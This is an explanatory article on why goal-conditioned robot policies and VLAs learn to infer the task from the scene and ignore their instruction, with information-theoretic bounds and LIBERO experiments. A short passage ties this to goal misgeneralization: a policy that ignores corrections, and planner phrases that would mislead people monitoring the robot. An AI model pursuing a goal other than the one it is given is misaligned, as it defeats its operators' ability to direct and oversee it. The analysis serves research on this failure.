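# When the Scene Gives Away the Task: Why Goal-Conditioned Policies Learn to Ignore Their Goal Input

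## Giving a policy a goal, and how it can learn to do without it

In machine learning, a policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent receives to its next action. A goal-conditioned policy receives an observation of its surroundings and a separate goal input that states the task. In the same kitchen, a goal-conditioned robot should open the drawer when the goal input is "open the drawer" and light the stove when it is "turn on the stove". Engineers build policies this way so that one network can do many tasks and a person can choose among them by changing the goal input. But if each scene in the training data came with only one task, the network can infer the task from the scene and may never learn to use the goal input.

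### Policies, goals and two ways to train them

A policy π(a | o, g) gives the probability of each action a, given an observation o and a goal input g. For a robot, the observation usually consists of images from one or more cameras plus readings of its joint angles and gripper. The goal input can be a sentence, a task number, a picture of the desired result or a handful of examples. The action may be one small movement, but in most recent systems for handling objects it is a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it queries the network again (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*).

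Some researchers, including Kadam and Parsa, count the instruction as part of the observation. The two have to be kept separate here because the question is which of them the action depends on. They also differ in that the policy receives the same instruction at every step of an attempt, while the observation keeps changing (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026).

There are two main ways to train such a policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Normally the reward function defines a single task, so the agent needs no goal input. In the goal-conditioned version, the reward depends on g. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, gives the agent 0 at every step until it comes within a small distance of the goal, when it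 gets 1 and the episode ends. The training procedure typically draws a goal at the start of each episode, as *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes. If it draws different goals for the same starting situation, an action that earns a reward in one episode can earn none in the next, so the policy has to use g to do well.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations instead. People perform each task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the observations and actions. The network then learns to reproduce the recorded actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, this is ordinary prediction: training looks for the policy π that minimises

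average of L(π(o, g), a) over all recorded (o, g, a),

where L measures the mismatch between the policy's output and the demonstrator's action. L compares actions with actions. No term in it depends on which input the policy used to identify the task, and most of what follows comes back to that.

Many of the policies in later sections are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. RT-2, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, introduced the term. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) states the premise behind the design, which is that the policy should inherit enough understanding of language from the original model to base its actions on the instruction.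 That is a reasonable hope, but a policy can represent an instruction correctly without using it to choose an action, and the imitation loss scores only the action.

### One set of demonstrations, two rules

In a robot simulator called RoboTwin, Gerigk and colleagues set up a table with a cube in the middle, a blue mat on the left and a red mat on the right. They used 200 demonstrations for each of two instructions, "place left" and "place right". The background was brown in every "place left" demonstration and white in every "place right" demonstration.

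A network could learn to place the cube on the side that the instruction names. It could also learn to place it left on white tables and right on brown ones. On all 400 demonstrations the two rules give the same answer, so if the movements are equally accurate, the training loss is equal too. More demonstrations of the same kind would not separate them. The rules come apart only when someone changes the pairing:

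| Table | Instruction | Seen in training? | Instruction rule | Table rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | "place left" | Yes | Left | Left |
| Brown | "place right" | Yes | Right | Right |
| White | "place right" | No | Right | Left |
| Brown | "place left" | No | Left | Right |

The top two rows are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training data, here including the combination of table and instruction. The bottom two rows are crossed cases, which pair a goal with a scene that went with a different goal in training. A test is out-of-distribution when it departs from the training data in some way. Crossed cases are unusually clean out-of-distribution tests because only the combination is new. The white table and the words "place right" both appeared in training, so an unfamiliar object or word cannot explain a failure.

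A tester needs to try both crossed cases because two other rules, which combine the table color and the instruction, also fit all 400 demonstrations. Under the first, the policy places the cube left only if the table is white *and* the instruction is "place left", and otherwise places it right. Under the second, it places the cube left if *either* condition holds. Each rule passes one crossed case and fails the other, so a tester who tried only white tables with "place right" could mistake a policy using the first rule for one that follows instructions. Real networks are messier than any of these rules because they can rely on both inputs to different degrees.

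A failed crossed case also doesn't prove that the policy followed the scene, because the robot may have just dropped the cube. Gerigk and colleagues therefore report both the success rate and a shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed cases in which the policy attempts the task suggested by the scene. A clumsy policy can have a low success rate and a shortcut rate of zero. In their RoboTwin test, each side has its own arm, so they determine which task the policy attempted by checking which gripper closes nearest the cube.

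Redundancy is the degree to which the observation already predicts the goal in the training data. The standard measure is the conditional entropy H(g|o), the average uncertainty about the goal, in bits, that remains after seeing the observation. In the example, a person who has not seen the table faces two equally likely instructions, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing the table removes all of it, so H(g|o) = 0 and the redundancy is complete. If one demonstration in ten on each table had carried the other instruction, with actions to match, H(g|o) would be about 0.47 bits. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *LangForce* that H(g|o) also caps how much information the goal can add about the action.

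A conditioning shortcut is a rule the policy has learned that infers the task from the observation instead of taking it from the goal input. It is a special case of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, which is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For robots, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the factors that produce the observation into those that should determine the action, such as the instruction and object positions, and those that should not. They define shortcut learning as the policy's output depending on the second group. That definition is broader than the one needed here, because it includes a policy that locates the cube by a scratch on the table but may still follow its goal input, for example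 by going left when told to.

Redundancy makes a conditioning shortcut possible but not inevitable, because the instruction rule fits the same data. The table rule accurately summarizes the demonstrations, and it would cause no trouble in a factory where white tables always mean "left". It is wrong only because the designers meant the instruction to decide, and nothing in the 400 demonstrations records that intention.

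### When the edit has no effect

Under the table rule, changing the instruction doesn't change what the agent does. A person can type "place right" and the arm will still set the cube down on the left. Rephrasing the request doesn't help, because the choice of side never depended on the words. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, since the table rule scores exactly as well as the instruction rule on familiar pairings.

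How much this matters depends on how often crossed cases come up in use, and they may never come up if scenes and goals stay paired as they were in training. But people mostly need a goal input when they want something other than what the scene suggests, such as for the robot to leave the dishes this time or to put the cup somewhere new.

Goal inputs can also come from another model. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical systems in which one model breaks a request into subtasks and passes each, often as a short phrase, to a separately trained policy that moves the robot. Some of these systems also accept corrections from a user during the task. If the lower-level policy has a conditioning shortcut, a better plan or a timely correction won't change what the robot does. The phrases would also mislead anyone monitoring the robot, because they appear to describe what it is about to do.

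Alignment researchers call the broader problem goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to a reinforcement learning agent that keeps its abilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent stops being competent, and argues that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to every kind of learning, including imitation. It requires only that the system could have done the intended task and that its behaviour instead fits some other goal. The network does not have to represent a goal or have anything like a desire.

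The robot at the white table meets that definition. It can place cubes on the right, as it does on every brown table, and its behaviour fits the goal "do what this colour of table calls for". Unlike an agent with no goal input, which has only its past training to go on, this robot is given the correct goal in plain words when it acts, but it responds to the table's colour instead.

### LIBERO and its four suites

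Many of the experiments on robot policies use *LIBERO*, a benchmark whose layout happens to separate scenes that give away the task from scenes that don't. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn new tasks one after another without losing the old ones. According to Kadam and Parsa, it has since become the most widely reported benchmark for VLAs. A simulated robot arm works with household objects on tables and in kitchens. Each task consists of an instruction, a starting arrangement and a condition that the simulator can check, such as In(ketchup, basket), and comes with 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm.

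LIBERO's creators divided its 130 tasks into three suites of ten, called Spatial, Object and Goal, and a collection of 100. They set aside ten longer tasks from that collection as a suite now known as Long. VLA researchers normally use the 40 tasks in these four suites, as *DIVA* (2026) explains. The sample tasks below paraphrase the list in *VLA-Trace* (2026), and the last column follows from the task files, which *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined one by one.

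| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | Sample task | Does the scene give away the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The starting arrangement, and so which of two identical bowls to move | Put the bowl from the top drawer on the plate | Yes, through the arrangement |
| Object | The object to put in the basket | Put the ketchup in the basket | Yes: ten scenes, one task each |
| Long | Nearly everything; most tasks have two parts | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it | Almost always: nine scenes for ten tasks |
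| Goal | Only the goal | Put the bowl on the cabinet | No: one scene for all ten tasks |

In Spatial, Object and Long, nearly every scene goes with a single task. The usual shorthand, which Lian and colleagues also use, is that every scene does. In Spatial, all ten tasks use the same set of objects, so "scene" has to mean the particular arrangement. The one exception is a living room in Long, where the instruction may be to put either the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce or the cream cheese and the butter in the basket. The inventory in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also shows this exception.

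If every task has the same number of demonstrations and o is the first observation of an attempt, H(g|o) is 0 bits in Spatial and Object. In Long it is 0.2 bits, because two of the ten tasks cannot be told apart from that observation. In Goal it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is the maximum for ten tasks.

Liu and colleagues wanted each of the three small suites to isolate one kind of knowledge (where things are, what they are, what to do with them), and holding the rest fixed is a sensible way to do that. As a by-product, each task in Spatial and Object has its own layout, while all ten tasks in Goal share one. The standard test also uses the same pairs of scene and instruction as training. A policy that follows instructions and one that recognises layouts could therefore both score perfectly on Spatial or Object, and only experiments can settle which kind current robot policies resemble.

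The link between scene and task in these suites comes from the demonstrations, and the scenes themselves permit other tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) takes scenes from the Object suite, keeps the layout and the robot's position the same, and changes only the object named in the instruction, using six different targets per scene. The robot could carry out any of the six instructions, but the original data paired each of those scenes with only one task.

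## How much a policy loses by ignoring its goal

The first image of an attempt leaves no uncertainty about the task in LIBERO's Object suite and about 3.3 bits in its Goal suite. Using the goal input can lower a policy's training loss by at most these amounts. This limit follows from a short argument in information theory, and several papers use it to explain why robot policies ignore instructions. The limit is correct, but some of these papers draw a stronger conclusion than it supports.

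### What a goal is worth in bits

Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin toss provides 1 bit, and a draw from ten equally likely tasks provides about 3.3. Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

H(g) = Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)).

To compute the conditional entropy H(g|o), the measure of redundancy, we apply the same formula to each group of cases that share an observation, then average the results over all observations.

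A training loss can have the same form. Suppose the policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and each training example adds log₂(1/π(a|o,g)) to the loss, where a is the action the demonstrator took. This is the log loss, and it is small when the policy gave the recorded action a high probability. Demonstrators vary, so even the best policy with both inputs has an expected loss of H(a|o,g), the uncertainty about the action that remains given the observation and the goal. The best policy without the goal has an expected loss of H(a|o). The difference between them is the conditional mutual information,

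I(a;g|o) = H(a|o) − H(a|o,g),

which measures how much the goal helps to predict the action for someone who already has the observation.

The cap comes from adding up the uncertainty about the action and the goal together, which one can do in either order:

H(a|o) + H(g|o,a) = H(g|o) + H(a|o,g).

Rearranging gives

I(a;g|o) = H(g|o) − H(g|o,a) ≤ H(g|o).

The last step requires only that H(g|o,a), the uncertainty about the goal after seeing both the scene and the demonstrator's action, cannot be negative. This is true for any finite set of goals, even if the actions are continuous. So the expected log loss of the best policy that ignores the goal is at most H(g|o) higher than that of the best policy that uses it.

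The fullest published derivation is by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. They start from how people collect robot data. One instruction covers a whole video, and videos with different instructions rarely contain similar frames. They therefore assume that H(g|o) is at most some small number ε, and conclude that

lowest loss with the goal ≤ lowest loss without it ≤ lowest loss with the goal + ε.

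If the actions come from a finite list, the goal also can't be worth more than H(a|o), the uncertainty about the action given the observation. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses this inequality for information that a demonstrator had and the policy lacks, and an instruction the policy ignores is information of that kind. A one-armed robot reaching for a cube moves the same way whether it will later place the cube on the left or the right, so during the reach the goal is worth nothing, no matter how uncertain the goal is.

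Many VLAs minimise squared error or something close to it, which is not measured in bits. Lian and colleagues report training losses of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, but the gap of 0.05 is not 0.05 bits. A similar cap still applies to squared error. If an action coordinate always lies in an interval of length D, ignoring the goal raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by at most D²/2 times I(a;g|o), where I(a;g|o) is in nats. When H(g|o) is exactly 0, ignoring the goal input does not raise the lowest achievable loss, whichever loss is used, because a policy can work out the goal from the observation and produce exactly the same actions as a policy that reads it.

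### Breaking the pairing in a few episodes

Return to the white and brown tables. Suppose that the two instructions are equally common, that a share d of episodes breaks the usual pairing, and that the demonstrator always follows the instruction. Then

H(g|o) = d log₂(1/d) + (1 − d) log₂(1/(1 − d)).

Here the side on which the cube ends up reveals the instruction, so H(g|o,a) is 0 and the loss from ignoring the goal equals the cap:

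| Episodes that break the pairing | Number out of 400 | Extra loss without the goal, in bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 200 | 1 |

The extra loss rises fastest when few demonstrations are crossed. Eight crossed demonstrations out of 400 produce a seventh of the maximum extra loss. When 10% are crossed, the best policy that ignores the goal assigns the usual side a probability of 0.9. It loses 0.15 bits in each ordinary episode and 3.3 bits in each crossed one, so the crossed episodes account for about 70% of the average extra loss.

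Success rates are much less sensitive. With 2% of episodes crossed, a policy that always follows the table picks the correct side 98% of the time. In a test of 50 trials with the same mix as the training data, it would fail about once, and a tester could easily blame that failure on a clumsy grasp.

### Decision points

At d = 50%, the table carries no information about the instruction, so ignoring the goal adds a full bit to the loss for each choice of side. Training, however, averages the loss over every recorded step. Suppose a robot already holds the cube at the start of a 100-step episode and begins moving it left or right at the first step. If the second image shows which way the arm is heading, the goal adds information only at the first step, so ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.01 bits per step. With only 10% of episodes crossed, the increase is below 0.005 bits per step.

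A decision point is a moment when different goals call for different actions from the same observation. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) looks for such moments in recorded robot journeys, for example where a robot turned right toward a hallway but could have turned left toward a door. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam et al., 2019) calls them decision states and gives the example of a T-shaped maze, with the agent at the bottom and a possible goal at each end of the top bar. The agent needs the goal only at the junction, because both goals call for the same movement on the stem, and beyond the junction the agent's position reveals the goal.

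More generally, if the policy receives everything observed so far, the value of the goal summed over an episode of any length cannot exceed H(g|o₁), the uncertainty about the goal that remains after the first observation. This is because later observations depend on the goal only through the actions that led to them. A policy that receives only the current image can need the goal more than once, for example if two tasks pass through the same pose halfway. Predicting actions in blocks also somewhat increases the goal's average value per example. If the choice comes at step 50 and the policy predicts 16 steps at a time, 16 of the 100 starting points have the choice in their block, and the average rises to 0.16 bits.

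So even when the scene is ambiguous, the network has only a weak reason to use the goal on most of the data. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about robot datasets in general, since people usually record each task separately from start to finish. The small average also understates how much the goal matters. In LIBERO's Goal suite, a policy that guessed one of the ten tasks at the first step and then continued with that task would fail nine times in ten, yet over 100 steps its loss would be only about 0.03 bits per step above the minimum.

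Ignoring the goal between decision points isn't a defect in itself. Goyal and colleagues encourage it by subtracting a penalty proportional to I(a;g|o) from a reinforcement learning agent's reward. After training in mazes with two rooms, their agent solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while a standard goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half. Their agent had learned habits that served many goals, and it departed from them only where the goal made enough difference.

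Ignoring the goal becomes a problem when someone changes it partway through an attempt. If an agent is halfway along the left arm of the T and its new goal is on the right, it should turn around, but the training data contains no agent in that position with that goal. Chen and colleagues tested the robotic equivalent in the Goal suite by changing the instruction at various points during an attempt. Three VLAs that each succeeded more than 90% of the time with a constant instruction completed the new task in only 25% to 40% of cases.

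*DeRail* (2026) ran a similar test but varied when the switch happened. At each switch, the researchers discarded any movements the robot had planned and cleared its memory of earlier steps, so only the current observation could keep it on the old task. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, completed the new task 90% of the time after a switch at step 10, 52% at step 20 and 34% at step 25. The other four policies also did worse at step 25 than at step 10.

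In some of those failures, the policy may have registered the new instruction but failed because no demonstration covers the route from a half-finished grasp to the stove. *DeRail* examines the cause more directly in two further tests on the VLA OpenVLA-OFT. In one, the researchers held the image fixed, changed the instruction, and measured how much the network's attention shifted to other parts of the image. The shift at step 24 was 46% smaller in the main camera view and 55% smaller in the wrist view than at the start. This test covered four tasks from a single starting layout.

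In the other test, the robot was partway toward a bowl when the instruction changed to "remain still". It lifted the bowl anyway in all 20 trials. It still did so in 17 of 20 when the researchers masked everything except the robot and the bowl. When they froze both camera views at the images from the start of the episode, it never closed its gripper. Frozen images would hamper any grasp, so this last comparison is slightly confounded. Still, the results fit the idea that the gripper's position relative to the bowl, more than the rest of the scene, had become the cue for the task.

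### What the demonstrations cannot settle

When redundancy is complete, using the goal lowers the minimum loss by exactly nothing. What then decides whether a network reads the goal or works it out from the scene? Not the demonstrations, given three premises:

1. In the training data the observation determines the goal. Some function f gives g = f(o) in every recorded case.
2. The network can represent both policies: the goal-reading one, π(a|o,g), and the scene-reading one, π(a|o,f(o)).
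3. The training objective depends only on the policy's outputs for the recorded cases.

The two policies produce identical outputs on every training case, by the first premise, so they have identical losses, by the third. They differ only on crossed cases, where g is not f(o), and the data contain none. The intended rule is therefore not statistically identifiable from these data. Changing how the loss compares actions would still give both policies the same loss.

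Bayes' rule shows the same gap. Lian and colleagues write the ideal policy as

π(a|o,g) = p(g|o,a) p(a|o) / p(g|o).

On a training pair with complete redundancy, p(g|o,a) and p(g|o) are both 1, so the formula reduces to p(a|o), the policy without a goal. Lian and colleagues interpret this as the policy collapsing into one that ignores language. But on a crossed pair both terms are 0, so the formula gives 0/0, and the data leave the correct action undefined rather than equal to p(a|o).

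So something other than the action data has to break the tie, and it can do so by making one of the premises false. New data can make the first premise false. Chen and colleagues want examples that pair the same state with two instructions and a different action for each, because ordinary recordings contain no such contrasts. An added training objective makes the third premise false.

The architecture can break the second premise, for instance if the image encoder discards the color of the table. Replacing the image with a network's internal summary of it can increase the value of the instruction, although the derivation by Xu and colleagues mistakenly states that it cannot. If the summary omits the table color, the instruction's value rises from 0 bits to 1. The relevant quantity is the policy's uncertainty about the goal after it has processed the observation, which H(g|o) for the raw image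 may understate.

Even if all three premises hold, pretraining and the random starting weights can still determine whether the trained network uses or ignores its goal input.

### Does the bound stop a policy from learning to use its goal?

Lian and colleagues make the stronger claim that when H(g|o) is close to 0, the mutual information has to vanish, "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between action and instruction beyond what the image already captures. The dataset does contain no further dependency, but it doesn't follow that a network can't learn one.

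The I(a;g|o) in the bound is an average over the training pairs. A policy with the instruction rule scores 0 bits on those pairs, because the table already determines the instruction. The same policy scores 1 bit if it receives both instructions equally often at each table. Chen and colleagues use I(a;g|o) in this second way, to estimate how much a trained policy's actions respond to different instructions, so the redundancy of the training data does not limit their estimate.

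The claim would also rule out learning the table rule. With complete pairing, the table color adds nothing for a policy that already has the instruction, so its conditional mutual information with the action is 0 as well. If a value of 0 prevented learning, the network could learn neither the instruction rule nor the table rule, and would have no way to place the cube correctly even in training.

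Xu and colleagues conclude from the small gap in loss that the shortcut "causes" the final model to ignore language. But by their own inequality, giving a policy the goal never raises its minimum loss, and whenever the goal helps, only a policy that uses it can reach that minimum. The small gap shows that ignoring the goal raises the loss only slightly. Showing that training favors ignoring it requires a further premise, which several of the same researchers supply in a later paper, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a vision-only policy is simpler because it doesn't depend on the instruction, and that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is therefore biased toward it. That could well be true of many networks, but it is an empirical claim. A policy without the instruction has fewer inputs to handle, but it must still extract the task from pixels, which is not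 obviously simpler than telling two sentences apart.

Other versions of the argument are more careful. Glossop and colleagues use a lower bound on I(a;g|o) to motivate adding new instructions to existing recordings, and they state their assumption that more mutual information leads to better instruction following. Lian and colleagues write in their discussion section only that a fixed link between scene and instruction "may facilitate" the shortcut, which is about as much as the mathematics supports.

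Experiments with complete redundancy support the same conclusion. Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each filmed from its own camera angle. In crossed cases, the instruction called for one task while the camera angle matched the other. When the angles differed most, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of crossed cases. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same data, never did. But it completed the instructed task in only 10% of those cases, so the result is limited evidence that it followed instructions. A version of SmolVLA whose action-producing part began with random weights had an average shortcut rate of 17%, with large differences between three training runs on identical data.

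Their tests on a physical robot give a cleaner counterexample. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. SmolVLA still placed the cup as instructed in 77.5% of crossed trials, with a shortcut rate of zero. When the researchers added a blue towel behind every purple cup in the training data, the success rate fell to 47.5% and the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. H(g|o) was 0 bits both times because the cup color alone already determined the task, and the entropy doesn't measure how easily a network can pick up a cue. Each condition had only one training run and 40 crossed trials, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

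*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that the two models reversed roles when researchers left each scene as it was in training and asked for a different object. In 197 of 200 episodes, π0 first closed its gripper where the requested object had stood in training. SmolVLA went to the location for the scene's original task in 167 of 200, and OpenVLA-OFT did so every time. So neither π0's tendency to ignore instructions nor SmolVLA's tendency to follow them holds in every test. The outcome seems to depend on the combination of model, training data and cue, and a bound that depends only on the data cannot predict it.

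### When it helps to use the scene

The cap applies whenever scenes and goals are paired as they were in training. A policy that ignores its goal then loses no more than it did in training, and it loses nothing if the scene makes the goal completely redundant. Inferring the task from the scene is also often reasonable. Glossop and colleagues point out that people may ask a robot to go to a door only when a door is in view.

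The scene becomes useful when the instruction is vague. Suppose that 80 of the 400 demonstrations say only "place the cube", and that in those 80 the demonstrator chooses the side based on the table. A policy that relied on the instruction alone would have to guess the side each time and would get about half of them wrong. A policy that also used the table would get them right. Ideally, a policy would follow clear instructions and use the scene to fill in what vague ones leave out.

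However, vague instructions in the training data have a drawback, because they favor a rule that ignores the instruction. In this example, the table rule now fits all 400 demonstrations, while the instruction alone determines the task in only 320, so the two rules are no longer tied.

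## Why training scenes come to predict the task

Most redundancy arises from convenience. Arranging a scene takes time, so a person who has set one up records the same task in it repeatedly before moving on. Lian and colleagues report that in such data, a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet", and a bottle means "pick up the bottle". Scenes also come to predict tasks when researchers pool data from laboratories that look different, when objects always stand in the same places, and when a scene makes some tasks impossible. Rearranging scenes can remove most of this redundancy, but not the part caused by impossible tasks.

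### One task at a time

*MolmoAct2* (2026) lists a 2022 robot dataset with 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes, or about 378 episodes per instruction. The scene comes to predict the task when each task has its own arrangement of objects, not through repetition alone. If operators had recorded all 104 tasks equally often with the same arrangement on one table, the scene would have left 6.7 bits of uncertainty about the task.

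Rewording the instructions doesn't make the task harder to predict from the scene. MolmoAct2 used a vision-language model to rewrite the instructions in its robot data, which raised the share of distinct ones from 22% to 46%. This can replace useless labels such as "Test run", but "grab the cup" still calls for the same action as "pick up the cup". Paraphrasing makes only the wording harder to predict, so it doesn't raise I(a;g|o).

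In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) compute H(g|o) by counting all paraphrases as one task and arrangements that differ only by small random shifts as one scene. Some grouping of this kind is unavoidable because two camera images are almost never identical. If every image counted as its own scene, the goal would appear completely redundant in any dataset.

Their benchmark has 75 tasks in only six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, and the other two have 7 and 4. With equal numbers of demonstrations,

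H(g|o) = (64/75) log₂ 16 + (7/75) log₂ 7 + (4/75) log₂ 4 ≈ 3.78 bits.

By the same definition, the average over LIBERO's four suites is 0.88 bits.

Guo and colleagues built these scenes in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. In the simulator's own 50 tasks, the scene makes the instruction almost completely redundant. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a policy without instructions and added an output that names the task. From the first image of each test episode, it named the correct task 99.96% of the time, or 2 errors in 5,000. In LIBERO's Goal suite, its accuracy was 8.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

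The accuracy was still 99.92% in RoboTwin's randomized setting, which varies the look of the scenes, so this variation did almost nothing to hide the task. The instruction is needed only when several tasks share the same objects and arrangement.

### Pooling data from many laboratories

Developers often train general-purpose robot policies on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes from many separate projects. Each project has its own robots, cameras, furniture and list of tasks. A policy can therefore identify the project from the background, which narrows down the possible tasks.

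Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the sub-datasets used to train several well-known policies. Most of these sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Of 182,158 tasks in total, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. The researchers seem to have counted tasks by their wording, so a task phrased two ways would count as two.

To compare the images, they took the first frame of each episode and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a vector x of length 1. They then defined

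diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²),

where x and y are two frames from the same sub-dataset. Disparity, their measure of separation, has the same form, but x and y come from different sub-datasets. The number t sets how close two frames must be to count as similar. At t = 20, a pair with a squared distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.14, while a pair at 0.5 has a similarity of about 0.00005.

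Every sub-dataset scored far below standard image collections such as ImageNet on diversity. Even DROID, whose creators set out to collect varied scenes, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The score grows exponentially with squared distance, so a score a thousand times lower doesn't mean a thousand times fewer kinds of scene. Instruction diversity, measured the same way with a text encoder, was also much lower.

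The disparity result depends on t. The robot sub-datasets are further apart than the image collections when only very similar frames count, but closer together when looser similarity counts, because most of them show indoor tabletops. The sub-datasets therefore form tight clusters that are fairly near each other but barely overlap. Their instructions are also closer together than the text in the comparison datasets, because laboratories with almost no exact tasks in common still share skills such as picking things up and opening drawers.

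These scores describe images and instructions separately, so none of them measures H(g|o). Low visual diversity would be harmless if operators had recorded dozens of tasks at each table. Xing and colleagues therefore add a mathematical argument about how pooling links images and instructions.

### Two laboratories with nothing in common

Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of episodes. Let g be the instruction and v be something irrelevant to the task, such as the camera viewpoint. The laboratories share no instructions or viewpoints, and within each laboratory g and v are independent.

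Since no instruction occurs in both places, the instruction reveals the laboratory, which is worth 1 bit. The rest of its entropy is the average entropy within the laboratories:

H(g) = 1 + ½[H(g₁) + H(g₂)],

and H(v) has the same form. The viewpoint reveals the laboratory too, so it provides 1 bit about the instruction. By independence it provides nothing more, and I(g;v) = 1. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies to get the normalised mutual information:

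2I(g;v) / (H(g) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C = H(g₁) + H(g₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). They use it as a measure of spurious correlation and conclude that more diversity within each sub-dataset weakens the shortcut. Some cases show what the measure does and doesn't capture:

| In each laboratory, all equally likely | C | Normalised information | Raw information | Uncertainty about the task after seeing the viewpoint |
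|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 instructions, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 instruction, 4 viewpoints | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 instructions, 1 viewpoint | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The raw information stays the same because the viewpoint always reveals only the laboratory. With four instructions and four viewpoints in each laboratory, the normalised value drops to a third because the instruction and the viewpoint can each take more values. The viewpoint still rules out half of the eight instructions, but 2 bits of uncertainty about the task remain.

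The last two rows have the same normalised value but very different redundancy. Adding viewpoints halves the normalised value even though each viewpoint still determines the instruction completely. Only adding instructions leaves something for the goal input to determine. In training experiments, Xing and colleagues found that a wider range of viewpoints also reduced shortcuts. Lower redundancy cannot explain that result, but perhaps the cue became harder to learn.

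The instruction adds at most the 2 bits that the viewpoint leaves open, because the rest of the observation can also help identify the task. If each of the four tasks has its own object, the policy can tell them apart by the object on the table.

### Sharing some tasks and viewpoints

Their second proposition covers sub-datasets that overlap. It states that the normalised information is at most

(4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

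K is the sum of four shares. Each laboratory contributes the share of its episodes whose instruction also occurs in the other laboratory, and the share whose viewpoint does. K is 0 with no overlap and 4 with complete overlap, where the bound is 0. If each laboratory has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints, and the two laboratories share two of each, K is 2 and the bound falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The actual value is 1/10, and the raw information falls to a quarter of a bit.

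However, the bound does not hold in general. The proof treats a shared viewpoint as no evidence about the laboratory, which is true only if both laboratories use it equally often. Suppose one laboratory films 90% of its episodes from the left and, independently, opens a drawer in 90% of them and closes it in the rest. For the other laboratory, both figures are 10%. Every viewpoint and task occurs in both places, so K is 4 and the bound is 0. But in the pooled data, 82% of the episodes filmed from the left are drawer openings, compared with 18% of those filmed from the right. The mutual information is 0.32 bits. To remove the link, the laboratories have to match how often they use each viewpoint or how often they record each task.

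Uneven counts can have the same effect inside a single dataset. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes 120 demonstrations of a robot taking a book from a shelf. In 60, the book stands alone against a white background and the robot pulls it out horizontally. In the other 60, the book is part of a stack and requires a vertical pull, with a white background in 20 and a dark one in 40. The pull is therefore horizontal in 75% of the demonstrations with a white background, even though the data include vertical pulls against both backgrounds. A policy could learn to pull horizontally whenever the background is white, which would fail when the book is in a stack.

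### Are tasks and scenes independent within a laboratory?

Both propositions assume that the scene does not predict the task within one group's data. Xing and colleagues call this approximately valid because each group collects its data under controlled conditions. But operators tend to record one task at a time, which suggests that the assumption does not hold. If an operator records drawers in the morning and cups in the afternoon, anything that changes over the day, such as the light or the clutter behind the robot, becomes a cue for the task.

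Their own appendix gives three examples. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 data, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes coincided with switches between tasks. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In Language Table, however, only the lighting changed occasionally, independently of the task. Two of the three datasets break the assumption, though three examples are too few to show how common each pattern is.

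If instructions and viewpoints are linked within the laboratories, that information is added to the 1 bit from pooling:

I(g;v) = 1 + ½[I(g₁;v₁) + I(g₂;v₂)].

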